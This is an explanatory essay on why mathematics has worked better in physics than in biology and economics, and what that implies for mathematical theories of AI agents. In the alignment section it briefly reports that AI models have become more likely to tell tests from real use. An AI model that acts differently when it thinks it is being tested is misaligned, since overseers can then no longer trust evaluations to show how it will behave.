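# Why mathematics succeeded in physics more than in biology and economics, and what that suggests for theories of AI agents

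## What does it mean to formalize a science?

To formalize a subject is to state its concepts and claims in mathematics, so that people can derive consequences and check them. Physics is the standard example of success. Physicists describe the motion of planets, the light that atoms give off and the flow of electric current with a small number of short equations, and those equations often agree with measurement to many decimal places. Biologists and economists also use a lot of mathematics. Population geneticists calculate how gene variants spread, and economists model markets and whole national economies. But neither field has many laws as short, general and exact as the law of gravity.

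Scientists and philosophers disagree about why mathematics succeeded more in physics than in biology and economics, and the disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI safety researchers hope for a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of goals, that would do for AI what Newton's mechanics did for moving bodies. How reasonable this hope is depends partly on why mathematics worked so well in physics, and on whether AI systems are more like planets and atoms than like organisms and markets.

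### Laws, predictions and designs

People who call a formalization successful may have any of three achievements in mind, and a science can have one without the others.

A compact law is a short mathematical statement that covers a wide range of cases with few adjustable numbers. Newton's law of gravitation is the usual example. Two bodies of mass M and m, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force F = GMm/r², where G is the same constant everywhere. This law covers a falling rock, the orbit of the Moon and the tides. *Computational Platonism* (2025) reduces the puzzle of why mathematics succeeded in physics to the question "why are the rules of our universe short?", since a world could run on definite rules and still have no short description.

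Accurate prediction does not require a short law. A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and for decades nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the chain. In *Reasonably effective* (2006), the physicist Frank Wilczek listed protein folding, along with turbulence and friction, as common phenomena that remained "largely mathematical wilderness". In 2021 researchers at the company DeepMind published AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of many proteins about as well as laboratory methods can measure them. AlphaFold contains millions of numbers rather than a brief law of folding, and a computer adjusted those numbers until the program's output matched structures that biologists already knew.

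A theory can also guide people who build things. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) gives the example of flight. Inventors developed airplanes largely by trial and error, and their success helped motivate aerodynamic theory, which then made better aircraft possible. Aircraft designers calculate lift as ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Engineers often have to measure C in a wind tunnel, because the turbulent flow around a real wing is too hard to calculate exactly. But designers can still use the formula to work out that an airplane flying at half the speed needs four times the wing area to carry the same weight, if C stays the same.

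A complaint that biology or economics lacks compact laws is therefore compatible with good predictions in either field, and with useful engineering.

### Wigner's essay of 1960

The best-known statement of the puzzle is the physicist Eugene Wigner's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960). Wigner held that the usefulness of mathematics in these sciences borders on the mysterious and has no rational explanation. Beyond the elementary concepts, he thought, mathematicians choose concepts for the ingenious arguments and beautiful theorems they permit, whether or not anything in experience suggests them. His main example is complex numbers, which include a square root of −1. Mathematicians valued them for the theorems they made possible. Much later, physicists found that they could hardly state the laws of quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles,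 without them.

Wigner worried that a physical theory might predict very accurately without being the only theory that could. He compared the physicist to a man with a bunch of keys who has to open several doors in a row and always finds the right key on the first or second try. Such a man would begin to wonder whether each door has only one key.

Wigner also didn't take it for granted that nature has laws at all. His example is Galileo's discovery that two rocks dropped at the same moment from the same height reach the ground together. Wigner found this surprising for three reasons.

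The regularity Galileo observed in falling bodies holds everywhere on Earth and at all times. Wigner called this property an invariance. The more common word is symmetry, which means a change (here of place or date) that leaves the law the same. Wigner wrote that physics would not be possible without such invariances.

Most circumstances are also irrelevant to the outcome. The rocks land together in rain or sunshine, indoors or from the Leaning Tower, no matter who drops them. No general principle lists the irrelevant circumstances in advance, so experimenters have to discover them. Part of their skill is finding phenomena that depend on only a few conditions. According to Wigner, Galileo's most important step was to study only fairly heavy bodies, for which the air makes little difference.

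The law itself is that the time of fall does not depend on the body's size, material or shape. Newton's mechanics explains why. A body's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass m. Dividing the gravitational force GMm/r² by m cancels the falling body's mass and leaves an acceleration of GM/r². Near the ground this is nearly constant, at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and physicists write it as g. A body that starts from rest at height h then lands after a time t = √(2h/g), a formula that contains no property of the body and gives about two seconds for a drop of 20 metres.

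The formula does include the height h and g, which depends on the mass and radius of the Earth. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the same drop takes about five seconds. The law of gravity does not explain why the Earth has the mass it has, or why anyone let go of a rock at 20 metres. These are initial conditions, facts about a particular situation that must be supplied before the law can be applied. Wigner stressed that all laws of nature are conditional statements about what will follow if certain things are true now. Classical mechanics gives the accelerations of bodies when one knows their positions, but not whether the bodies exist, where they are or how fast they are moving. Explaining these initial conditions is a job for geologists and astronomers, who, Wigner remarked, "have a hard time with them".

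Physicists can predict an event only when they know all the relevant initial conditions, which Wigner regarded as an exceptional situation. Machines, such as his examples of radars and nuclear reactors, are predictable because their builders arrange for all the relevant conditions to be known. Wilczek makes a similar point about the view from a porch in New Hampshire, with a wind-rippled lake, pines, clouds and a pair of loons. He asks which part of the scene anyone could derive from beautiful equations. To see such equations at work, physicists have to build things like the Large Hadron Collider and then remove the noise from the data.

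Within these limits, the laws of physics are remarkably accurate. Newton could verify his law of gravity only to about 4 per cent. By 1960, according to Wigner, the same law had proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. In quantum mechanics, Heisenberg abstracted his original rules of calculation from problems that included the older theory of the hydrogen atom. The rules had no meaning for helium, whose two electrons move in a more complicated way. When physicists nevertheless applied the resulting matrix theory to helium, their calculation of its lowest energy level agreed with experiment to one part in ten million.

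Wilczek doubts that the effectiveness of mathematics is so unreasonable. He argues that scientists pick topics that suit mathematics, much as an archer can always succeed by drawing the bull's-eye around the arrow after it lands. Physicists have put far more work into ultrapure semiconductors in enormous magnetic fields than the subject's technological importance would justify, because a rich mathematical theory applies there. This must be part of the answer, but as Wilczek grants, it cannot be all of it, since people who look for elegant laws will find them only if the laws exist. Selection can explain why physicists work on gravity, but not why a rule that Newton checked to 4 per cent turned out to be far more accurate than that.

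Accuracy does not prove that a theory is correct. Wigner's example was the free-electron theory of metals, which describes many properties of solids very well although physicists regard it as a crude approximation. He wrote mainly about inanimate nature, but he thought that Mendel's laws of inheritance and the later work on genes might be the beginning of a comparable theory in biology.

### Trained networks, agents and alignment

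Today's AI systems are machines, but their makers do not foresee their behaviour the way a radar's designer does. Most are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes as layers of simple connected units, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. In a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones may combine edges into faces. Programmers start with roughly random weights, show the network many examples, and let an algorithm change the weights whenever the output is wrong. They do not write instructions for detecting edges or faces.

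Simon and colleagues give a standard form of the rule for these changes:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the set of all the weights at step t, and L (the loss) is a number that measures how badly the network performs. ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way, and η sets the size of the step. After an enormous number of steps, the result is a trained network, a neural network whose weights are learned automatically rather than set by hand. An engineer can record every weight at every moment. Because nothing about the process is hidden, Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to a theory. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that developers often find it difficult to predict what abilities a model will acquire or how it will behave.

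An AI agent is a system that pursues goals through actions such as creating files, using websites or handing tasks to other programs, with little or no human oversight. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

An agent-level theory describes a system by its beliefs, goals and choices, and leaves out its weights or parts. People use an informal version every day. If a colleague wants to catch the last train and believes it leaves at six, we can predict, without knowing anything about brain cells, that the colleague will leave the office before six. In the usual mathematical version, probabilities represent the agent's beliefs, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, represents its preferences. The theory predicts that the agent will choose the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by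 its probability.

This is quite different from the "learning mechanics" that Simon and colleagues propose, which is a physics of how a network's weights and errors change during training. One of its successes so far is a set of scaling laws, which developers use to decide how to allocate computing power. Learning mechanics could mature without talk of an AI system's beliefs and goals ever becoming precise, and the reverse is conceivable too.

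Alignment researchers have a practical reason to want an agent-level theory. Tests before release do not reliably predict how an AI system will behave in the world, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers therefore need something besides testing to support conclusions about situations that nobody has tried.

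Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, explained the idea using a hypothetical civilization that learned to fly before it had calculus or a theory of orbits. With enough trial and error it might get a rocket into space, but it would not know how to aim for the Moon. Its theorists would do well to begin with an easier question, such as how fast and at what angle to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no air. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how one could in principle direct a powerful AI system towards a specific goal. Soares thought that research on this problem, known as alignment, was at a similarly early stage.

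Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* takes Newton's *Principia* as its model. Just as the *Principia* allowed people to answer questions about motion, a mathematical account of what an agent is should allow them to answer questions about how agents may act and how to build them safely. Altair considers theory unusually important here because humanity may get only one chance to build a powerful system that is safe. Altair's later essay *Agent foundations* (2025) adds that AI reverses the usual order of science, because researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to find out what phenomena will follow.

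The cannonball is a good starting point for astronautics because gravity has a compact law and one can add corrections for the air and the mountains later. People dispute whether agency is like this, and one reader of Altair's essay asked why physics should be the model at all.

### Candidate explanations

There are several possible explanations for why mathematics succeeded more in physics than in biology and economics. Physics may owe its laws to symmetry, since a rule that is the same at every place and time needs to be discovered only once. Large-scale physical behaviour may depend on only a few features of the small-scale detail, and physical systems may divide into parts that can be studied separately. Organisms may resist short laws because natural selection kept whatever worked, which produced intricate structures. Physicists may have had the advantage of quantities such as mass and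 length, for which different observers using different instruments get the same results. People, unlike planets, may change their behaviour in response to theories about them. Or biologists and economists may have used the wrong mathematics.

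## Did mathematics really fail in biology and economics?

Israel Gelfand, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, thought that mathematics had failed in biology. He used to say that the ineffectiveness of mathematics in biology was the only thing more unreasonable than its effectiveness in physics. Borovik (2021), in *A mathematician's view of the unreasonable ineffectiveness of mathematics in biology*, recalls hearing this from Gelfand more than once in private conversations between about 1995 and 2005. Gelfand had worked in both fields. He led the team that did critical calculations for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and he researched biology for about fifty years.

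Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist who co-invented the RSA cipher, came to the opposite conclusion. As an undergraduate in the 1960s, he had thought of biology as "the science of things that smelled funny in refrigerators". By the 1990s it had become the study of information that cells store in DNA as strings of four letters, and he saw mathematics in the way cells transform that information. Borovik replies that Adleman's work on computing with DNA applies biology to computer science more than it applies mathematics to biology. Borovik sides with Gelfand "for the time being" because he thinks present mathematics is too weak for biology, but he grants that twenty years of progress in genomics may have made Gelfand's remark out of date.

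The two sides partly disagree about which mathematics counts. Borovik notes that Wigner had fairly advanced mathematics in mind. The biological successes below need little more than algebra, probability and some calculus, but they answered real questions, and we can check them against numbers.

### Genes, mutations and nerve impulses

Humans carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Suppose a gene has two variants, A and a, which make up fractions p and q = 1 − p of all the copies in a population. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, each child's two copies are random draws from the population's copies. A child gets A twice with probability p², a twice with probability q², and one of each with probability 2pq. This is the Hardy-Weinberg rule, which the English mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg derived independently in 1908. The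 share of A among the children's copies is p² + pq = p(p + q) = p, the same as before, so inheritance alone does not make a rare variant disappear.

The rule fits the MN blood group well, where a blood test can distinguish all three combinations. In one textbook sample of 1,000 British people, 298 had two copies of M, 489 had one M and one N, and 213 had two copies of N. M therefore made up 1,085 of the 2,000 copies, so p is 0.5425, and the rule gives about 294, 496 and 209 people. Doctors also use the rule to estimate how many healthy people carry a faulty gene. Cystic fibrosis requires two copies of such a gene, so if one baby in 2,500 has the disease, q² = 1/2,500 and q = 1/50. The share of healthy carriers is 2pq, or about one person in 25.

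The rule assumes a large population in which selection, migration and new mutations hardly matter. It also takes p as an initial condition, so explaining why a population has a particular p requires studying that population's history.

A more ingenious example comes from bacteria. When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, it kills nearly all the bacteria, but a few survive and their descendants are resistant. Some biologists thought contact with the virus made the survivors resistant, while others thought the survivors were mutants that had already been resistant. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to add the virus.

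*Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) tested indirectly whether the virus causes resistance or earlier mutations do, using the spread in the number of survivors across cultures. If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and the number of survivors should vary little between cultures. For rare independent events like these, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about equal to the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the number of resistant bacteria depends heavily on when the mutations occurred. A mutant that appears eight doublings before the test leaves 256 resistant descendants, while one that appears two doublings before leaves four. Most cultures should then contain few or no resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture should contain a huge number.

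As a control, Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single culture. The mean was 16.7 resistant colonies and the variance was 15, as expected from chance alone. They then grew 20 separate cultures from small, equal starting populations, and the mean was 11.35 and the variance 694. Eleven of these cultures had no resistant colonies, while one had 107. Resistance therefore came from mutations that happened before the bacteria met the virus.

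The same theory also estimates how often the mutation occurs. If mutations happen at random, with an average of m per culture, a fraction e⁻ᵐ of the cultures should have none. In another experiment, 29 of 87 cultures contained no resistant bacteria, which makes m about 1.1. Each culture held some 240 million bacteria, so there was roughly one mutation for every 200 million bacteria.

Luria and Delbrück were also lucky in their choice of organism. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that about half of all bacteria have an immune system, CRISPR-Cas, that lets them acquire resistance from contact with a virus. The strain in the experiment had no working CRISPR-Cas system. If it had, the result would probably have been less clear, just as Galileo's would have been if he had used feathers.

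The third case looks most like physics. A nerve impulse is a brief change in voltage that travels along a nerve fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, set out to account for it using measurements on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Their equation for the current through the fibre's membrane is

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − E_K) + g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) + g_L(V − E_L)

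Here V is the voltage across the membrane and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time, at different speeds. A small rise in V makes m increase quickly, so sodium flows in and V rises further. A slower fall in h then shuts off the sodium, while a slower rise in n lets potassium out, and the voltage comes back down.

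Calculated and recorded impulses looked very similar, but there were differences. According to *The Hodgkin–Huxley Model of the Action Potential*, a textbook chapter, the model fired after a rise of about 6 millivolts, compared with 10 in the experiments, and its peaks were too sharp. The impulse travelled at 18.8 metres per second in the model and 21.2 in the experiments. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (2025) emphasizes that Hodgkin and Huxley achieved this without assuming anything about the structures that let the ions through. But they had to fit the curves that govern n, m and h to data from squid, and other nerve cells need new curves and often additional currents. In that respect, their equation is more like the formula for a wing's lift than the law of gravity.

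### Markets that economists designed

The clearest successes in economics are cases where economists wrote the rules. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidders can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose a licence is worth 10 million to a firm. If the best rival bid is 8 million, a bid of 10 million wins and the firm pays 8 million, while a bid of 7 million would lose the auction and forgo a profit of 2 million. If the best rival bid is 12 million, the firm can win only by paying more than the licence is worth.

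Vickrey's argument is a theorem, but it does not guarantee a good sale. When New Zealand used second-price auctions for radio spectrum in 1990, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, the second-highest bid. The simple theorem also leaves out the possibility that a licence for one region is worth more to a firm that holds the neighbouring one.

The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed that the American sales that began in 1994 offer all the licences at once, over many rounds. Bidding on every licence stays open until nobody makes a new bid on any, so firms can switch to a different combination as prices rise. Firms that stop bidding lose the right to bid later, which prevents them from waiting to see what others do. The first sale raised 617 million dollars for ten licences, and many other governments adopted the design. Economists were much less able to predict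 revenue than to design the sales. In 2000 Britain raised about 650 euros per inhabitant from its licences for mobile internet, and a few months later the Netherlands raised about 170. The economist Paul Klemperer attributed much of the difference to the number of bidders. The Netherlands offered five licences and already had five operators, so newcomers had little reason to compete.

Matching theory deals with allocation without prices, such as assigning places in public schools. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the basic procedure in 1962. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their lists. A school may drop a student it was holding when one it ranks higher applies. The procedure stops when there are no more rejections. No student and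 school then prefer each other to their current matches. If Ana prefers another school to her own, she has already applied there, and that school rejected her in favor of students it ranks higher. Students also cannot gain by misreporting their preferences.

New York City adopted a version of this procedure for its high schools in 2003. The year before, about 30,000 students had ended up at a school they had not listed. In the first year of the new system the number was about 3,000.

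These economists had arranged the relevant conditions themselves, as the builders of Wigner's machines did. Students differ in many ways, but the procedure uses only their lists and the schools' rankings. Mathematical formulas for pricing options also succeeded in practice, although traders' use of the formulas affected the prices.

### Forecasts, orbits and turbulence

Economists do much worse at predicting an economy that nobody designed. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. These countries had 153 recessions, and the average private forecaster had predicted five of them by April of the year before each one. More recent forecasts have also missed large changes. In December 2020, US Federal Reserve policymakers' median projection for inflation in 2021 was 1.8 per cent,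 but it was above 5. A year later they projected 2.6 per cent for 2022, and it was again above 5. In December 2022 they expected the economy to grow by 0.5 per cent in 2023, and it grew by about 3. Their inflation forecast for 2024, a calmer year, was close to right.

Physics has failures of prediction too. Newton's laws give an exact formula for two bodies that attract each other, and the orbit is an ellipse if they stay together. Astronomers have no comparable formula they can use for three bodies. Wilczek recounts that Newton said only this problem, as it arose for the Moon, ever made his head ache, and that Henri Poincaré's work on it led to ideas now central to chaos theory. Today people calculate a planet's position by having a computer work through the equations in small steps.

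Even astronomical predictions have a limit. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres after ten million years, but after a hundred million years it grows to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. So a system can follow a short and very accurate law and still have an unpredictable future. Astronomers are still better off than economic forecasters, because they know the law and can calculate how long their forecasts will hold.

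Turbulence, which Wilczek counted as mathematical wilderness, does have one famous result. A turbulent fluid contains large swirls that break up into smaller ones, until friction turns the motion of the smallest into heat. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who was Gelfand's teacher, asked how much energy the swirls of each size carry. He assumed that the way large swirls break into smaller ones is the same at every size in between. The answer can then depend only on the rate ε at which energy passes down through the sizes and on the wave number k, which is large for small swirls. The units settle the rest. The energy E(k) has units of m³/s², ε has m²/s³ and k has 1/m. The only combination of ε and k with the right units is

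E(k) = C ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3)

where C is a pure number that experimenters have to measure. Halving the size of the swirls doubles k and divides E(k) by about 3.2.

Experiments confirm the rule, and it holds in machines, the oceans and the Sun. But Borovik quotes the turbulence expert Alexandre Chorin, who found it disturbing that the rule often appears where Kolmogorov's assumptions clearly fail. The rule also describes only the overall distribution of energy, so a pilot can't use it to predict where the next gust will hit.

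### Did physicists keep the easy problems?

Given cases like these, the contrast between the sciences may come partly from how people have divided up the subjects. Simanek and Holden, in *Biology*, tell a joke in which physicists hand any problem that gets too complicated to the chemists, who pass it on to the biologists, who give it to the sociologists. If there is some truth in this, physics looks mathematical partly because people kept the name "physics" for the problems that mathematics could handle.

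Abbott (2013), in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics*, adds that people forget the mathematics that did not work, because researchers publish the models that survive and not the millions that failed. Researchers also prefer linear systems, in which the effects of two causes add up, because the mathematics is much easier. In Abbott's own field, electrical engineering, engineers in the 1970s could derive a transistor's behaviour from physical principles in elegant equations. Transistors are now so small that effects that were once negligible make those equations inaccurate, so designers rely on empirical models in simulation software.

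The philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers proposed measuring the usefulness of mathematics by the share of pages in pure mathematics that have a scientific application, and guessed that this share would be very low. Leifer (2015), in *Mathematics is Physics*, replies that most pages by theoretical physicists may also be irrelevant to reality, such as those on the many nineteenth-century mechanical models of the ether. Even if only 0.01 per cent of pages in pure mathematics had an application, that might be far more than chance would produce. Leifer would also give more weight to important mathematics, but admits that mathematicians may consider a subject important partly because it has applications.

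Forgotten failures cannot explain much of the difference between the sciences, because biologists and economists forget their failures too. The division of subjects does explain some of it, which is a reason to compare particular problems instead of whole sciences. But neither kind of selection accounts for the accuracy of the laws that survive. If people try a thousand unrelated formulas on one measurement, one of them may well agree to three digits by luck, but it is unlikely to match the further digits that a better instrument reveals. Later tests of Newton's law of gravity were about 40,000 times stricter than his own, so a formula that had passed the first test by luck would have had roughly one chance in 40,000 of passing them. Theory and measurement of the electron's magnetism now agree to about one part in a trillion. Harvey (2012), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics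 in the Natural Sciences*, also treats this predictive power as the crucial evidence, but concludes from it that mathematics exists independently of us, a stronger claim than the argument about selection requires.

Smolin (2015), in *A naturalist account of the limited, and hence reasonable, effectiveness of mathematics*, objects that the simplest version of a law always turns out to be wrong. Physicists could add terms to any famous equation that are too small for present instruments to detect, and sooner or later they find that some correction is needed. This is a good reason to doubt that the equations copy nature exactly. But the corrections are usually tiny. In the best-known error in Newton's account of the planets, Mercury's orbit turns by about an extra hundredth of a degree per century. Biologists and economists have also chosen problems that suit mathematics, yet one of their best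 equations is off by 11 per cent on the speed of a nerve impulse.

### Where mathematics worked

Borovik remarks that arithmetic is effective in biology whenever there are distinct and stable objects to count. The successes above mostly fit this description. Copies of a gene variant are interchangeable in the Hardy-Weinberg rule, Luria and Delbrück could treat their bacteria as interchangeable until one mutated, and every sodium ion carries the same charge. Participants in the auctions and school systems differ, but the rules reduce each one to a bid or a list. Engineers do something similar when, as Abbott describes, they force a device to operate in the range where a simple model holds.

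The description does not fit every case. Kolmogorov's rule works although nobody can say where one swirl ends and the next begins, and the planets are easy to count but unpredictable in the long run. Having countable parts is also not enough if the parts are not alike. A statistical office can count the households and firms in a national economy, but they differ in ways that affect what they do, and nobody wrote the rules by which they decide.

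## How much of physics' success comes from symmetry?

Galileo's rocks fall the same way in Pisa and in Padua, this year and next. Islami (2016), in *A match not made in heaven*, argues that such symmetries are the main reason mathematics works in physics, and reads Wigner's essay as offering this answer as well as posing the puzzle. If regularities changed with place or time, nobody could test a proposed law by repeating an experiment, and we could not apply a result from one laboratory anywhere else. Islami describes three levels of knowledge: events, regularities among events (laws), and regularities among laws (symmetries). Someone who knows the symmetries therefore knows something about laws that nobody has discovered yet.

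According to the oldest symmetries in physics, an experiment gives the same result if it is moved to another place, turned in another direction, run at another time or carried along at a steady velocity. A passenger on a smoothly running train, for example, can pour tea just as at home. These symmetries hold only when everything that affects the result is changed together. A pendulum clock runs slower on a mountain than at sea level, but this doesn't break the symmetry of place, because the clock was moved without the Earth. If both were moved together, the clock would keep the same time.

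### From symmetry to a conserved quantity

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, for a large class of physical laws, every continuous symmetry has a corresponding quantity that stays constant. Proving the simplest case takes only Newton's mechanics and a little calculus.

Take two bodies on a line, at positions x₁ and x₂, with nothing else nearby. Suppose the forces between them come from a stored energy V(x₁, x₂), such as the energy of a spring that joins them. The force on each body is the rate at which V falls as that body moves:

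F₁ = −∂V/∂x₁ and F₂ = −∂V/∂x₂

If the law does not depend on position, then shifting both bodies by the same distance a leaves the energy the same:

V(x₁ + a, x₂ + a) = V(x₁, x₂)

The right-hand side does not contain a, so the left-hand side cannot change when a changes. Its rate of change, starting from a = 0, is ∂V/∂x₁ + ∂V/∂x₂, and this must be zero. The two forces therefore add up to zero. By Newton's second law, the force on a body equals the rate of change of its momentum p, which is its mass times its velocity. So

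d(p₁ + p₂)/dt = F₁ + F₂ = 0

and the total momentum never changes. Suppose a compressed spring pushes apart two carts that were standing still. If the 2-kilogram cart rolls away at 3 metres per second, the 3-kilogram cart must roll the other way at 2 metres per second. We can work this out without knowing anything about the spring.

Similar arguments show that energy stays constant if a law is the same at all times, and that angular momentum stays constant if the law is the same in all directions. Noether's theorem covers laws that physicists can derive by finding the path that makes a total called the action a minimum, or at least stationary. Friction does not fit this form without further work.

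### Ruling out laws before the experiment

Symmetry also lets physicists discard most candidate laws before they collect any data. The energy of two bodies could depend on seven numbers: three coordinates for each body and the date. An experimenter who tried ten values of each would need ten million measurements. If the law is the same at all times, the date doesn't matter. If it is also the same everywhere, only the three differences between the bodies' coordinates can matter. If it is also the same in all directions, the energy can depend only on the distance r between the bodies, and ten measurements are enough.

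But symmetry doesn't determine how the energy depends on r. Gravity, whose energy is proportional to 1/r, passes the test, and so does a spring. Newton needed astronomical observations to choose the inverse-square law. Einstein relied more on symmetry. He started from the requirement that the laws, including the speed of light, be the same for all observers in steady motion, and revised mechanics to fit. Before that, according to Islami, physicists had treated symmetries as consequences of the laws.

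Another symmetry concerns units. Metres and seconds are human labels, so a correct equation must stay correct when we switch to feet and minutes. Dimensional analysis uses this requirement to find equations, and Kolmogorov derived his rule for turbulence this way. Borovik tells how Enrico Fermi dropped pieces of paper as the blast wave of the first nuclear explosion passed in July 1945. The wave moved them about two and a half metres, and Fermi used that distance to estimate a blast equal to ten thousand tons of TNT. Physicists told Borovik that Fermi had most likely used dimensional analysis.

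The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor later applied the method to photographs of the same explosion. Taylor assumed that the radius R of the fireball depends only on the energy E, the time t since the explosion and the density ρ of the surrounding air. Energy has units of kg·m²/s² and density has kg/m³. Dividing E by ρ gets rid of the kilograms and leaves m⁵/s², and multiplying by t² leaves m⁵. The only length one can make from the three quantities is therefore the fifth root of Et²/ρ, so

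R = C(Et²/ρ)^(1/5), or E = ρR⁵/(C⁵t²)

where C is a pure number. Taylor calculated that it is close to 1 for air. In the photographs, the fireball had a radius of about 130 metres after 0.025 seconds. With C = 1 and a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, E is 1.2 × 130⁵ / 0.025², or about 7 × 10¹³ joules. This equals about 17,000 tons of TNT. The official figure is about 21,000, so Fermi's estimate was too low by roughly half. The formula also implies that the radius grows as t^(2/5), which gives 187 metres after 0.062 seconds. The photographs showed 185.

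Taylor still had to know which quantities to put on the list. He left out the size of the bomb and the pressure of the surrounding air because they hardly matter at that stage of the explosion, and he could not have learned that from any symmetry.

### One electron stands for all

Physicists can also swap any two electrons without changing anything they can observe. This symmetry of labels saves them a lot of work. The most accurate measurement of the electron's magnetism used a single trapped electron, and physicists accept the result for all electrons. A medical researcher who cures one mouse has to repeat the experiment on many more mice, and then on people. The fact that electrons are identical is also part of why no two of them in an atom can share the same state, and therefore why the elements form a periodic table.

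These symmetries are discoveries that could have turned out to be false. Chien-Shiung Wu's 1956 experiment on radioactive decay showed that the mirror image of a process is sometimes impossible, though physicists had long expected it always to be possible. Islami adds that the symmetry of time is only approximate, because the universe looks different now than it did billions of years ago, and that the energy of the universe as a whole is therefore not constant.

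A bigger difficulty with using symmetry to explain the contrast between the sciences is that the symmetries of physics hold for everything, including turbulent air and living bodies. A falling cat obeys conservation of momentum as strictly as a falling rock does. If symmetry is the explanation, there must be some reason why it helps astronomers more than biologists.

### Organisms as products of history

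*From physics to biology by extending criticality and symmetry breakings* (Longo and Montévil, 2011) concludes that physical objects are interchangeable and follow determined paths, while each biological object is particular and follows only one of many possible paths. A physicist can treat a falling stone as any body of mass m and calculate the one path it must follow. A mouse, however, is the product of a long history, and its ancestors could have evolved in many other ways.

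Longo and Montévil (2017), in *From Logic to Biology via Physics*, extend the argument to the variables themselves. Physicists list the relevant variables before they calculate. For planets, these are positions and momenta, and the list stays the same however the planets move. Even when an outcome is unpredictable, as with the roll of a die, the possible results are known in advance. Biologists have no such list for evolution. Wing area, for example, made no difference to survival until animals could fly, so a biologist before then would have had no reason to include it in an equation. If the relevant variables keep changing, no symmetry among them lasts, and biologists cannot expect a conserved quantity like momentum.

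Longo and Montévil go as far as arguing that every cell division changes the symmetry, because the two new cells are not identical, and that even the bacteria in a clone are not interchangeable. But for some purposes those bacteria can clearly be treated as interchangeable, as in Luria and Delbrück's ten samples from a single culture. Longo and Montévil grant something similar for the cells that secrete erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The body needs enough of the hormone in total, no matter which cells make it.

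Whether two organisms are interchangeable therefore depends on the question. The argument is strongest for evolution over long periods, where nobody can list the future variables, and much weaker for a week-long laboratory experiment. Longo and Montévil also propose a theory of their own, in which an organism permanently resembles iron at the exact temperature where iron loses its magnetism. They acknowledge that nobody has yet developed the mathematics for this.

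### Energy and utility

The historian Philip Mirowski made a different complaint about economics in *More Heat than Light* (1989). Neoclassical economists, whose approach has dominated the field since the late nineteenth century, explain prices by assuming that people choose whatever gives them the most utility. Mirowski argued that the school's founders copied the mathematics of energy from the physics of their day, although economies contain no matching conserved quantity.

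Irving Fisher's 1892 thesis, *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, compares a consumer to a particle. The extra utility from a little more of each good acts like a force, and the consumer is in equilibrium when the forces along every axis balance. Fisher wrote that the particle's equilibrium is the point where net energy is greatest.

*More Light and Less Heat* (Hands, 1992) explains where the analogy between energy in physics and utility in economics fails. A falling stone loses potential energy and gains energy of motion, and the sum stays constant. If utility corresponds to potential energy and income to energy of motion, then utility plus income should stay constant too, but the two have different units, so the sum has no meaning. Potential energy also depends only on where the stone is, not on how it got there. For utility to behave the same way, people would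 have to get the same utility from soup and cake in either order, and consumption could never change anyone's tastes.

Hands accepts that the borrowing happened but doubts that it did so much damage, because energy was only one influence on the field. Economists also drew on the idea of the invisible hand, by which self-interest serves the common good, on a conviction that economic events must be traced to individuals, and on evidence about how markets behave. They also could not carry the analogy with energy all the way through. A complete match would require a rise in income to increase purchases of every good by the same percentage, salt as much as holidays, and this is false. Modern demand theory uses a weaker condition, which is itself a symmetry. Suppose that an extra penny on the price of a gram of tea leads a shopper to buy two more grams of coffee a month. An extra penny on a gram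 of coffee should then lead the shopper to buy two more grams of tea a month, provided the shopper gets enough money each time to stay equally well off. Little of this structure survives when economists add up many shoppers. Hands points out that the standard assumptions about individuals place almost no restrictions on total demand in a market.

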